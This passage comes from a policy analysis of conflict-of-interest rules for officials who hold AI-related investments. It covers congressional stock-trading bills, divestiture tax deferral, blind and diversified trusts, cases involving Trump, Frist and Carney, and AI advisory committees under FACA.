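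Members would also sell their old shares slowly. Eggers and Hainmueller found that the median congressional portfolio turned over about 23% a year. At that rate, a member who bought nothing would still own about 59% of the original shares after a two-year House term and 21% after a six-year Senate term. A purchase ban might slow sales further, because members couldn't buy back what they sold while in office.

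A notice rule stops officials from trading on a secret only if the secret comes out before the notice period ends. If a senator learns on Monday that the government will announce new chip limits on Friday, a seven-day notice period prevents her from selling in time. If the announcement is a month away, she can give notice, wait a week and sell. She could also give notice every week and sell only when it suited her, unless the rule required her to complete each sale. The Federal Reserve's 2022 rules prevent this by barring officials from withdrawing a notice.

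Most studies find that ordinary members of Congress have little or no advantage as investors, so banning them from buying shares targets the less important harm. A ban makes more sense for party leaders, whose trades may have benefited from inside information.

### How executive branch officials sell

A nominee for a Senate-confirmed post files a financial disclosure report, and ethics officials compare the holdings with the duties of the job. The nominee then signs an ethics agreement that lists the assets to sell, the outside posts to leave and the matters to avoid. The nominee normally has three months from confirmation to comply, though ethics officials can allow longer in cases of unusual hardship. Section 208 still applies in the meantime, so a new head of chip export licensing who still owns Nvidia shares must leave Nvidia's licences to someone else.

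Some agencies also list investments that their people may not own. The Postal Service's Board of Governors, for example, has such a list, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that licensed AI models could similarly bar its staff from owning shares in AI developers, chip designers and data centre companies.

A fixed list of banned shares has an advantage over making officials sell case by case. The SEC's reported practice of making staff sell a company's shares before investigating it may have helped those staff avoid losses. If everyone sells the listed shares on joining an agency, before learning about any case, the timing of the sale can't reflect secret information. But the agency would have to keep adding companies to the list as more of them moved into AI.

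Congress applies a similar rule to some of its staff but not to its members. Under a Senate rule, certain committee aides must sell substantial holdings that their committee's actions may directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee approves another arrangement. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee might therefore have to sell Google shares even though senators on the committee could still buy them.

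### Deferring the tax

Selling shares that have risen a lot can lead to a large tax bill. The government eases that bill with a certificate of divestiture, which an official must get from the Office of Government Ethics before selling. According to the office's regulation, reducing the tax burden helps attract and keep highly qualified people.

Under the U.S. Code's *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, the official has 60 days from the sale to put the money into permitted property, which means Treasury securities or diversified funds. The gain that is taxable straight away is then:

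taxable gain now = sale price − amount reinvested (but never more than the whole gain)

Suppose an official bought AI shares for $100,000 and sells them for $1 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on investment gains, the immediate tax is:

| | Taxable gain now | Tax now |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $900,000 | $214,200 |
| Certificate, $800,000 reinvested | $200,000 | $47,600 |
| Certificate, $1 million reinvested | $0 | $0 |

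The official owes the remaining tax when they sell the new investments. If the official still owns them at death, the heirs can usually avoid the tax.

The Office of Government Ethics refuses certificates of divestiture for assets that officials bought when a rule prohibited the purchase. It can also refuse to give the same person a second certificate. In the regulation's example, an official owns $25,000 of shares in a company and may keep $15,000 under an exemption. He can get a certificate for the extra $10,000 or for all of his shares. If he keeps $15,000 and the price rises, he can't get another certificate for the excess. Selling everything is safer when shares are as volatile as those of AI companies.

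Special government employees, as David Sacks was at the White House, cannot get certificates of divestiture, which let officials defer capital gains tax on assets they sell to avoid conflicts of interest. Temporary advisers from the technology industry therefore don't get this tax relief, though some of them have the most to sell.

Members of Congress do not qualify for the tax deferral either, because the statute covers only the executive branch and judicial officers. If Congress required its members to sell their shares, it could extend the deferral to them, but voters might object to a tax break for rich politicians. An August 2026 proposal to make the president sell assets raised a similar problem. Accounting Today's *Trump may net tax windfall in crypto bill divestiture plan* (2026) reported that he might receive a tax benefit from it.

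### Private AI companies and venture funds

Selling $200,000 of shares in a private AI developer may take months, because the company can often block a sale and outside buyers know little about its finances. Employees who leave with unvested shares must either give them up or persuade the company to pay out early, and an early payout could make them grateful to a company they will regulate.

A private stake is also hard to value. If investors valued a company at $2 billion in its last funding round, a 0.1% stake is worth $2 million on paper. A buyer might offer only $1.4 million, because the round took place a year ago and the investors in it received extra rights. Another buyer, hoping for the official's goodwill, might pay $3 million. Without a market price, an ethics office would find it hard to tell whether a buyer had paid a fair price or given the official a gift.

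Interests in venture funds can be hard to sell. Investors have usually promised to pay in more money later, and the fund's manager must normally approve any transfer. People who run a fund also have a right to part of its future profits, and that right may be impossible to sell. When one of them leaves to become an official, the fund could instead agree to pay them a fixed sum. The official would then gain nothing if a new AI policy made the fund's companies more valuable, but would still depend on the fund being able to pay.

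One bill in Congress, the End Congressional Stock Trading Act, would give members five years to leave hedge funds and other complex investments, compared with 180 days for ordinary shares. Five years may be realistic for a venture fund, but it is longer than two House terms, and members don't have to sit out votes that affect their investments while they wait. If the deadline were shorter, with extensions for members who can show they have tried to sell, fewer members would vote on companies they partly own.

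### The three main bills

The Stop Insider Trading Act, sponsored by Representative Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, would ban members of Congress from buying shares but let them keep those they already own. The Restore Trust in Congress Act, from a bipartisan group in the House, and the HONEST Act, led by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would both require members to sell their shares.

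| | Stop Insider Trading Act | Restore Trust in Congress Act | HONEST Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Members, spouses and dependent children; the December 2026 version adds the president, vice president and Supreme Court justices | Members, spouses and dependent children | Members, president, vice president, spouses and dependent children |
| Existing shares | May keep | Must sell within 180 days, or 90 days for new members | Must sell |
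| Sales | Allowed with 7 to 14 days' public notice | Allowed only until the deadline | Members must stop 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Penalty | $2,000 or 10% of the trade, whichever is greater, plus any gain | 10% of the investment, plus any profit | One month's pay or 10% of each unsold investment, whichever is greater |

All three exempt diversified funds, so members could still own Nvidia through an index fund.

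The penalties differ most for small holdings. Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year, so the minimum penalty under the HONEST Act, one month's pay, is $14,500. For a $15,000 holding, a member would pay $2,000 under Steil's bill and $1,500 under the Restore Trust in Congress Act, not counting any gain given up. For a $500,000 holding, the basic penalty is $50,000 under all three bills.

Requiring members to forfeit their gains can matter more than fining them. The Congressional Research Service lists no such requirement for the HONEST Act. If a member illegally kept $500,000 of AI shares while they rose 30%, the gain would be $150,000 and the act's penalty at most $65,000, unless the ethics committee fined the member again. Stricter penalties would also do little if the ethics committees waived them, as they often waive late fees now.

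For AI policy, the exemptions may matter as much as the penalties:

- **Private companies.** The version of Steil's bill that the Congressional Research Service analysed covers only securities of publicly traded companies. A member could buy part of a private AI developer the day before voting on a bill to regulate it. The other two bills cover securities more generally but exempt small businesses, and a young AI company might qualify as one. The End Congressional Stock Trading Act has a better version of this exemption, which applies only if the small business presents no conflict of interest.
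- **Spouses' pay.** All three bills make some allowance for shares that a spouse receives from an employer. If a senator's husband works at an AI laboratory that pays him partly in shares, the family could have far more at stake than most members with Nvidia stock.
- **Trusts.** Steil's bill exempts investments in a trust over which the member and family have no authority. The other two would require members to sell what they hold in blind trusts.

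Steil's bill would also take effect 180 days after becoming law, so members could spend six months buying the shares they wanted to keep.

### Votes in 2026

The bipartisan group's bill had momentum early in this Congress. According to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026), it failed when Democratic leaders demanded that any ban also cover the president and vice president. It never received a committee hearing, according to *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* (Griffiths, 2026). Hawley's bill passed a Senate committee in 2025 but stalled before reaching the floor.

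On 22 July 2026 the House passed Steil's bill by 232 votes to 198, with 13 Democrats in favour. Republicans had added to it a requirement that voters show photo identification at the polls, which Democrats called a "poison pill". Several of the 13 Democrats faced close elections. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who opposed the bill, said he understood how hard it was for such members to vote against anything called a stock trading ban.

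The Senate voted 53 to 47 on 30 September to begin considering the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that members of both parties acknowledged the bill would not fully ban trading. The vote is weak evidence of how many senators would support trading limits alone, because they were also voting on the identification rule.

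After Democrats won the House in November, Republicans revived the purchase ban as HR 11142. They pulled a planned vote on 1 December because some Republican members thought the bill too weak, but the House cleared the way for a debate the next day. On 4 December Steil introduced a wider version that also covers the president, the vice president and Supreme Court justices. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *New GOP Stock Trading Bill Covers President and Justices* (2026), noted that he had not toughened other parts that critics disliked. Officials could still keep the shares they already owned.

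ABC News reported in *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) that the House would probably vote the following week. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican from the bipartisan group, said he would support the new version. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, promised that his party would pass a "comprehensive stock trading ban" in January. His promise leaves open whether members would have to sell the shares they already own, because a ban could cover trading alone.

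A purchase ban that covered the president would stop trades like those his accounts made in early 2026, unless it exempted the accounts as a trust outside his authority. According to his report to the Office of Government Ethics, his accounts bought between $1 million and $5 million each of Nvidia and Broadcom, another chip company, on 10 February, and Microsoft shares in the same value range on 19 March. The ban would still let him keep his much larger existing stake in Nvidia.

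In April 2026 the Senate barred senators and their staff from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Under Senate rules, an aide who knows that an AI bill is about to fail can no longer bet on the outcome, but a senator with the same knowledge can still buy an AI company's shares, subject to insider-trading law.

### Arguments about making members sell

The House Ethics Manual, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says members should not have to "fully strip themselves of worldly goods". It also argues that selling only conflicting assets makes little sense for legislators because, unlike officials who regulate one narrow area, they vote on every part of the economy. This is a good objection to asking each member to sell a personalised list of shares, but a weak one to a ban on all individual shares. Under such a ban, members could move the money into diversified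 funds, and nobody would have to decide which companies conflict with their work.

According to the manual, members who sell may also lose touch with the economic interests of their constituents. Owning a farm or a shop could well teach a member something about the people who work in one. Members learn less about most voters' lives from owning a large block of Nvidia stock, and an index fund would still give them a stake in how the economy performs. Amiram and colleagues found weak evidence that members learn from their shares. The exemptions for small businesses also let members keep the kind of ownership for which the manual's argument is strongest.

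Opponents also worry that a ban would discourage good candidates, but the cost should be small for someone with ordinary listed shares. Eggers and Hainmueller found that the average member of Congress trailed the market by about 2.8% a year from 2004 to 2008, so moving $500,000 into an index fund would have earned that member about $14,000 more a year. Some members enjoy picking stocks or expect to do better than average, but that is a poor reason to let them vote on matters affecting companies whose shares they own.

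The objection is stronger for the founder of an AI company or an engineer with unvested shares. If they had to give up most of their wealth to enter Congress, few would run, and Congress would lose people who understand the technology. It could still get some of their knowledge by hiring technical staff or hearing expert witnesses. A longer deadline for selling private stakes would also help, but would prolong the conflict of interest.

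A ban would also burden families, since a spouse who never ran for office might have to sell shares bought before the marriage. But if the ban left out spouses, a member could easily avoid it by trading in a husband's or wife's name, and the family's financial interest would be unchanged. Exempting a spouse's pay is a reasonable compromise for most jobs, but it is hard to defend when the employer is an AI company that the member helps to regulate.

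### Evidence on the effects of bans

Existing agency rules provide only limited evidence of how well such restrictions work. Rajgopal and White found an abnormal return among SEC staff, but that figure covers trades from before and after the agency tightened its trading rules in 2010, so it does not show on its own whether the tighter rules reduced profits from inside information.

The Federal Reserve's rules are a closer comparison, because they bar senior officials from buying individual shares and require them to hold most investments for at least a year. The Fed still appointed new presidents in Dallas and Boston in 2022, which suggests that strict rules don't make such posts impossible to fill. But nobody knows who turned the jobs down, and a central banker's career is very different from a politician's. The Fed has so few senior officials that even a large change in their returns would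 be hard to distinguish from luck.

Research on politicians' pay gives some idea of how candidates respond to money. Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013), in *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?*, compared Italian towns on either side of a population threshold above which mayors are paid more, and found that higher pay attracted better-educated candidates. Fisman, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Labor Supply of Politicians*, studied a reform that equalised pay in the European Parliament. Doubling a member's salary made them 23 percentage points more likely to run again, but higher pay brought in members from less selective universities.

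Both studies suggest that money affects who runs, but their findings differ on whether higher pay improves the quality of candidates. A ban on owning shares also differs from a pay cut because it would cost a few people a great deal, while those who own no shares would lose nothing. In the tax example, the immediate bill of $214,200 is more than a member earns in a year. The member would have owed much of this tax eventually, so extending certificates of divestiture to Congress would remove a large upfront cost without raising anyone's salary.

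## Blind trusts and independently managed accounts

Officials who don't want to sell their investments or recuse themselves from decisions can have someone else manage the investments. In the United States, the strictest arrangement is a qualified blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without the official's knowledge or involvement. A managed account is much looser, because the official hires outside managers but can still see what they buy.

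### How a US blind trust works

Executive branch officials must consult the Office of Government Ethics before they approach a trustee, according to its pamphlet *The Qualified Trust Program*. The trustee has to be a financial institution, such as a bank, where the official and their family have nothing more than deposit accounts. It can't ever have been the official's investment adviser. Members of Congress get approval from their chamber's ethics committee instead.

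The official may give the trustee a goal for the portfolio, such as steady income, but may not say what to buy or avoid. Once the trust exists, the official can contact the trustee only in writing, and the ethics office must approve each message in advance. The official may ask for cash but may not ask what the trust owns. The trustee reports the total value of the official's interest every quarter and the total income once a year. The trustee also files the trust's tax returns.

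The main weakness of a blind trust is that officials know which assets they put in, so only those the trustee buys later are hidden from them. Under the ethics office's rules, an original asset still poses a potential conflict until the trustee has sold it or its value has fallen below $1,000.

Blind trusts are expensive and burdensome, and the Office of Government Ethics says the executive branch has had very few of them. The office recommends them mainly for people with large holdings whose duties affect many industries.

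### A chip maker's shares in a blind trust

Suppose an official puts $1 million of shares in one AI chip maker into a blind trust. The trustee soon sells 60% of them and later sells the rest.

| Stage | What the trust holds | What the official knows |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | $1 million of the chip maker | Everything |
| After the partial sale | $400,000 of the chip maker, $600,000 of other investments | That some of the chip maker's shares remain, but not how many |
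| After full diversification | $1 million of other investments | That the chip maker's shares are gone, but not what replaced them |

A blind trust does not reduce decision bias on the day it is set up, when it still holds the assets the official put into it. If those assets include $1 million in chip company shares, and the shares rise 10% because the official loosens chip export limits, the trust gains $100,000.

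After the partial sale, the same decision would earn the official only $40,000. But the trustee tells the official only when an original holding is entirely gone, so the official may still expect to gain $100,000 and be just as tempted as before the sale.

The quarterly reports may also give the sale away. Suppose that over the next quarter the chip maker's shares rise 40%, the wider market rises 5% and the trust's value rises 19%. If the trust's other investments follow the market, the official can work out the share w still in the chip maker:

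0.40w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.19, so w = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

The official can now estimate that 40% of the trust is still in the chip maker. In practice, the estimate would be rougher because the other investments won't follow the market exactly, and it would be nearly impossible to make in a quarter when the chip maker's stock and the market rose or fell by about the same percentage.

A trust is blind only if it is fully diversified, and even then the official can make good guesses about some of its holdings. A trustee who buys shares in a broad range of large US companies will probably buy Nvidia, because it is such a large part of the market.

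Blind trusts work best for listed shares, which are also the shares officials could most easily sell themselves. Shares in a private AI company are harder to make blind because the trustee may not find a buyer. If a founder's stake can't be sold, the founder knows that the trust still owns it.

### Diversified trusts

The law treats the assets in a qualified diversified trust as free of conflicts from the first day, even though the official knows what they are, because it limits what can go in. The initial portfolio must consist of easily sold securities, with no more than 5% in any one asset and no more than 20% in any one economic or geographic sector. It can't include securities of a company with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility.

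The Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012) explains that an official's actions are unlikely to affect any one company or sector enough to materially raise the value of the whole portfolio. In a $1 million portfolio, the largest allowed holding is $50,000. If that holding rises 30%, the official gains $15,000, or 1.5% of the portfolio.

An official with $1 million of chip shares would have to sell nearly all of them before setting up a diversified trust, and presumably all of them if the official licenses chip exports.

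The limits are percentages, so very rich officials can keep large stakes, such as $5 million under a 5% limit on a $100 million portfolio. The sector limit may also miss much of an official's exposure to AI. A chip designer, a data centre landlord and a power company belong to different sectors, but shares in all three could fall if a new law slowed the building of data centres.

### The president's managed accounts

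President Trump's shares are in managed accounts. His spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News in November 2026 that outside institutions run the accounts with "computer-based model portfolios that automatically replicate recognized indexes, such as the Schwab 1000", which covers about 1,000 large US companies. Ingle said neither Trump nor his family can influence what the managers buy or when they trade.

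Earlier descriptions were less consistent. In May, Ingle told NOTUS that the president's children managed his assets in a trust, while the Trump Organization, the family business, said outside institutions had sole authority over investment decisions. Trump's son Eric called the arrangement a blind trust. These statements could all be partly true if the children oversee a trust that hires the institutions. But the White House has not named the institutions, so outsiders can't ask them what instructions they received.

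The trading pattern offers some support for the White House. *'A huge problem'* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of about 28,700 trades in 17 months, more than all members of Congress combined. Direct indexing tends to produce this kind of pattern, though frantic stock-picking could too. In direct indexing, an investor owns the individual shares in an index instead of a fund that tracks it. Software can then sell shares that have fallen, using the losses to reduce the investor's tax bill, and replace them with similar ones.

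In *Trump's 927-page disclosure is just a normal Tuesday for direct indexing* (Gioino, 2026), Mo Al Adham, whose company Frec sells direct indexing, says a typical account makes 500 to 2,500 trades a quarter. Trump reported more than 21,000 trades in 2025 and listed eight accounts, an average of about 660 trades per account per quarter. Al Adham's team also noticed that on a day when technology shares dropped, the accounts sold Nvidia, Apple and other related shares together, as an algorithm might.

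Al Adham has a commercial reason to make direct indexing look normal. His team also found a smaller group of trades that looked ad hoc. Even if software made 99% of the trades, a few hand-picked ones would be enough to profit from inside information, and the filings don't show which trades were automated. Al Adham suggests adding a box to the form to show whether a trade came from a managed account. When a client's job bars them from choosing their own trades, Frec writes to the employer to confirm that the client has no control over the account. Trump's managers could publish a similar letter.

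Critics object that the accounts are not blind, whoever runs them. *What Donald Trump Knows About His Stock Investments* (NOTUS, 2026) reports that Trump signed a 112-page list of his trades on 8 May 2026 and certified that it was accurate to the best of his knowledge. He may not have read the list and could hardly remember thousands of trades, but to have a conflict of interest he needs to know only that he owns a lot of Nvidia stock, which newspapers have reported many times.

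Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, is right that outside managers don't remove a conflict of interest, but the conflict would be milder if the managers follow an index, as the White House claims. Anyone could test that claim by comparing the companies' weights in Trump's annual report with their weights in the index, but only roughly, because the report gives values in wide ranges.

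The two harms call for different features:

| Arrangement | Informational advantage | Decision bias |
|---|---|---|
| Managed account | Reduces it if the official gives the managers no instructions or tips | No effect, unless the managers spread the money widely |
| Blind trust, original assets unsold | Reduces it, but the official may be able to order a sale | Little effect |
| Blind trust, original assets sold | Largely ends it | Removes the stakes the official knew about |
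| Diversified trust | Largely ends it | Keeps each stake small relative to the portfolio |

If Trump moved the money into an ordinary index fund, he would have almost the same investments and far fewer trades to explain, but he would lose the tax benefit of selling individual shares at a loss. According to Roytburg, essentially every president since Lyndon Johnson has used a blind trust, held index funds or just owned Treasury securities.

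### Bill Frist's hospital shares

Senator Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican, had trusts that for years were blind only in name. His father and brother founded the hospital company HCA. He put his HCA shares into blind trusts in 1995 and moved them to new ones in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frist Addresses Sale of Stock in Family’s Healthcare Company*. He became Senate majority leader while Congress was passing laws that affected hospitals.

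The Washington Post's *Letters Show Frist Notified Of Stocks in 'Blind' Trusts* reported that trustees had written to Frist and the Senate 15 times since 2001 about assets going into or out of his family's trusts, which he once described as "totally blind". The trustees told him in one letter about new HCA shares worth $500,000 to $1 million, and in another about shares worth $750,000 to $1.5 million. He may not have known his total holding, but he knew that he owned a lot of HCA stock.

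In June 2005, Frist told the trustees to sell all his shares in the company. The rules allowed this, even though they barred him from knowing how many shares he had, according to a news story by Katz. The trustees finished selling by 1 July, two weeks before the price fell 9%, CBS News reported. For every $1 million of shares, he avoided a loss of about $90,000.

Prosecutors and the SEC investigated Frist's sale of HCA shares for 18 months and brought no charges, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No charges as Frist stock inquiry ends* (2007). Frist said he had sold only to remove the appearance of a conflict. Company insiders had been selling HCA shares since January, which made the timing of his sale look more suspicious but doesn't show that anyone tipped him off.

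The trusts didn't work for Frist, even if he did nothing wrong. For ten years he had a known stake in an industry he helped to regulate, and he still came under suspicion when he sold it. If he had sold the shares when he entered the Senate, nobody could have linked the sale to the 2005 results. A senator who puts a family stake in an AI company into a blind trust today could end up in the same position.

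### Mark Carney and Brookfield

Canadian ministers must sell assets that government decisions could affect, or put them in a blind trust. A trustee may report the trust's overall value but not what it contains. The minister can give the trustee general instructions, which the federal ethics commissioner must approve. These can set how much risk to take but normally can't name industries.

Mark Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, until January 2025 and became prime minister two months later. At the end of 2024 he held 409,300 Brookfield stock options worth about US$6.8 million, according to Parliament Audit's *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026). A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value can change by a much larger percentage than the share's. If Brookfield traded at $50, a 10% rise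 would add $5 to the value of each option, and Carney's options would gain about $2 million, or 30%.

The ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, acknowledged that Carney knows which assets he put in his blind trust and could profit from decisions that raise their value. His testimony appears in the *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026), by the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Von Finckenstein added that the trustee may have sold the assets since. That possibility would reduce the conflict of interest only if Carney believed it, and two witnesses noted that the commissioner had also said the contents of blind trusts don't change often.

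Canada therefore adds a conflict screen, under which Carney's chief of staff and the country's top civil servant keep certain decisions away from him. The Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Annex A* lists 103 entities that the screen covers, though a few appear twice. Carney had managed or overseen investing for 25 of them. Most of the others are included as a precaution.

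The screen works like a recusal and has similar gaps. Carney can still take part in decisions that affect the companies as members of "a broad class of persons", according to iNFOnews' *Carney’s ethics filing reveals details of conflict of interest screen on Brookfield*. Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy pointed out, in a committee transcript on openparliament.ca, that Brookfield is involved in AI data centres. A tax credit for everyone who builds data centres could fall under the exception and benefit Brookfield. Hardy also asked how the public could trust a screen run by people who report to the prime minister.

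In April 2026 the ethics committee recommended that prime ministers sell all such assets within 60 days of taking office, because putting them in a blind trust "does not constitute true divestment". Carney's Liberals published a dissent. The committee also wanted to narrow the exception for broad decisions when a leader's interests are so extensive that a material benefit is foreseeable. That change might matter more for data centre policy than the trust does.

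### Whether blind trusts work

No published study seems to have examined whether officials' returns or decisions change after they set up blind trusts. The US executive branch has too few of these trusts for a good comparison. Blind trusts also hide an official's investments from both the official and the public, so researchers and reporters can't check them.

The integrity commissioners of Ontario and Quebec told the ethics committee that they had seen no evidence that blind trusts fail. Eight Ontario ministers and five Quebec ministers had blind trusts at the time. Both commissioners get information from the trustees, so they would probably notice if a minister gave forbidden instructions, but they would be much less likely to notice if a minister favoured a company whose shares were in the trust from the start. Their experience is therefore better evidence about whether ministers use inside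 information to trade than about whether ministers' investments bias their decisions.

Commissioners often know when a trustee sold a minister's original shares, so they could help researchers by checking whether the minister treated the company differently after learning of the sale.

### Why bills in Congress disagree about them

The HONEST Act would ban new blind trusts for members of Congress and require members to sell the assets in existing ones within 180 days. According to Open States, the Senate committee that approved the bill published no written report, so there is no official explanation for the ban. It is probably there because the bill aims to end members' ownership of individual shares, and a member whose Nvidia shares are in a trust still owns them.

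Other bills treat blind trusts as a solution, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- **TRUST in Congress Act.** Members would have to put their shares in a blind trust and keep it until at least 180 days after leaving office.
- **Bipartisan Restoring Faith in Government Act.** Members could choose between selling and a blind trust.
- **No Corruption in Government Act.** Its ban on owning shares would not apply to shares in a blind trust.

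These bills make sense if the main worry is members trading on inside information. They also spare members from owing large taxes immediately, since a trustee can sell gradually. But the slower the trustee sells, the longer members vote on legislation affecting companies they know they hold shares in.

The STABLE GENIUS Act would require members of Congress to put their cryptocurrencies and other digital assets in a blind trust, which would have to sell them within six months. If Congress applied the same rule to AI shares, the trustee would choose when to sell, so the timing could not reflect a member's inside knowledge, and the member would soon have no stake left to protect. Shares in private AI companies would probably need a longer deadline.

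## AI advisory bodies in the United States

The US government gets much of its outside advice on AI from committees whose members keep their jobs, often at AI companies. Whether Section 208 applies to members depends on how officials classify them when appointing them. This classification can also determine whether members must report their financial holdings, so two executives from the same company could give the same advice while only one might have to disclose what they own.

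### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after finding that advisory committees had multiplied and that the public knew little about them. The act covers a group that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the act in the 2023 fiscal year.

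Such a committee must file a charter that defines its task. It must announce its meetings in advance, normally hold them in public, and let anyone inspect its records. Under the U.S. Code, its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The committee can only advise, and federal officials make the final decision.

The balance rule is weakest for the most prominent committees. An agency that creates a committee on its own authority must submit a plan showing how it will find members with different views. The president and Congress don't have to submit a plan for the committees they create, so a president who wants a council of like-minded people faces little outside oversight.

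Many groups that advise on AI escape the act altogether:

- **Groups of officials.** FACA does not cover a committee made up entirely of permanent federal employees. In October 2026 a new government task force on AI, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, held its first meeting and planned a study of risks, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). If only officials sit on it, its meetings can stay private, however many companies it consults.
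- **People who advise individually.** The act does not cover people whom officials gather to hear separately, without asking for a joint recommendation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, reported on a White House lunch about AI that September. Guests at such a lunch can press the president on export limits without a charter, a public notice or minutes.
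- **Subcommittees.** A subcommittee that reports to its parent committee, and not directly to an official, is exempt. It can draft a recommendation in private for the full committee to approve in public.
- **Committees that Congress exempts.** A law that creates a committee can also excuse it from some or all of the act.

### How a label decides the ethics rules

Most outside members are either special government employees or representative members. The government expects the first group to give their own best judgment and the second to speak for an interest, such as chipmakers or a trade union. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) sets out the consequences:

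| | Special government employee | Representative member |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views the member gives | Their own | Those of a company, industry or other group |
| Financial report | Yes, usually confidential | None |
| Section 208 | Applies | Does not apply |
| Agency review for conflicts | Yes | No |

There is a decent reason for the difference. Everyone on a committee knows that the chip industry's representative will defend the chip industry and can take that into account. But the label shows only which interest the member represents. A union's representative might own $300,000 of Nvidia shares, and neither the agency nor the other members would know.

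If the law creating a committee doesn't specify how to label its members, agency officials decide. They have an incentive to label members as representatives, because the agency then doesn't have to review them for conflicts and the members don't have to file a financial disclosure form. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies were using the representative label for members who gave independent expert advice.

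Special government employees on FACA committees get two concessions that other officials don't. The first is an exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations for conflicts that arise from a member's outside job. It lets the member advise on a matter of general applicability, such as a safety standard for all large AI models, if the matter would affect the member's employer in the same way as similar companies. The exemption does not cover shares the member owns in the employer.

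Suppose an engineer at a listed AI developer joins a committee as a special government employee. She earns $300,000 a year and owns $400,000 of the company's shares. An exemption for general matters would let her advise on a safety standard despite her salary, but she would first have to sell shares because her holding exceeds the $25,000 limit for a listed company. Even if she sold them all, she could not advise on a government contract with her employer, because a contract is not a general matter.

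The second concession is that committee members can get waivers more easily. Most officials can get a waiver only if their financial stake is too small to be likely to affect their work. For a committee member, the appointing official must instead review the member's financial report and certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

A stake of any size can pass that test. A chief executive with $100 billion of shares in a chipmaker could not credibly call that stake insubstantial, but could still pass if an official decided that nobody else knew as much about making chips. The test favours the most conflicted candidates, because the people with the most valuable knowledge often have the most to gain.

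### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which compete for defence contracts.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence met in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to open it to the public. The government argued that all the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have put the commission outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District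 of Columbia ruled that they were temporary employees and that the act applied. He noted that the law creating the AI commission had exempted a cybersecurity commission from the act but not the AI commission.

EPIC (2020) reported that the commission held its first public plenary meeting on 20 July 2020. Its final report was due the following March, so the public could follow only the last part of its work.

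The members' finances stayed private even after the meetings were opened. As federal employees, the commissioners had to report their financial interests, and Schmidt's report ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues'. When EPIC asked for Schmidt's report, the government withheld all of it, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, listed some of the investments he considered relevant to Schmidt's influence on AI policy, including Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sells AI to the military, and a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. According to a later count reported in PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, Schmidt's venture funds and others in which he had a stake had invested in at least 57 AI companies.

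MIT Sloan noted that Schmidt drew attention in 2022 for not publicly disclosing AI investments he held while chairing the commission. CNBC, which had reported on the investments, found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. The failure was mostly in the rules, which allowed his disclosure report to stay confidential, so the public had no way to judge a conflict that ethics officials could see.

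The commission said on Twitter in September 2021 that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of them already law. It called for a single defence bill to add hundreds of millions of dollars for AI, money that could help companies like Rebellion. But Schmidt had long argued in public that the United States had to compete harder with China, so he might well have recommended the same spending even without his investments.

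One of Schmidt's investments instead gave him a reason to want milder policies towards China than the ones he was recommending. In 2019 his private foundation made a $17 million investment that Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts among his ties to Chinese AI. It is fair to call Schmidt heavily conflicted, but nobody has shown that the money changed his advice.

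Schmidt's influence also outlasted the commission. In 2021 he co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that grew out of the commission, and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, helped to set it up. Schmidt was still the project's chair and main funder in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). As a private group, the project can keep making recommendations to Congress without open meetings or financial reports.

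### The National AI Advisory Committee and the Homeland Security board

The National AI Advisory Committee was a more ordinary body. In January 2021, Congress passed a law requiring that the committee be set up to advise the president on national AI policy, and the Commerce Department appointed 27 members in April 2022. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, several professors, a trade union official and Bajraktari.

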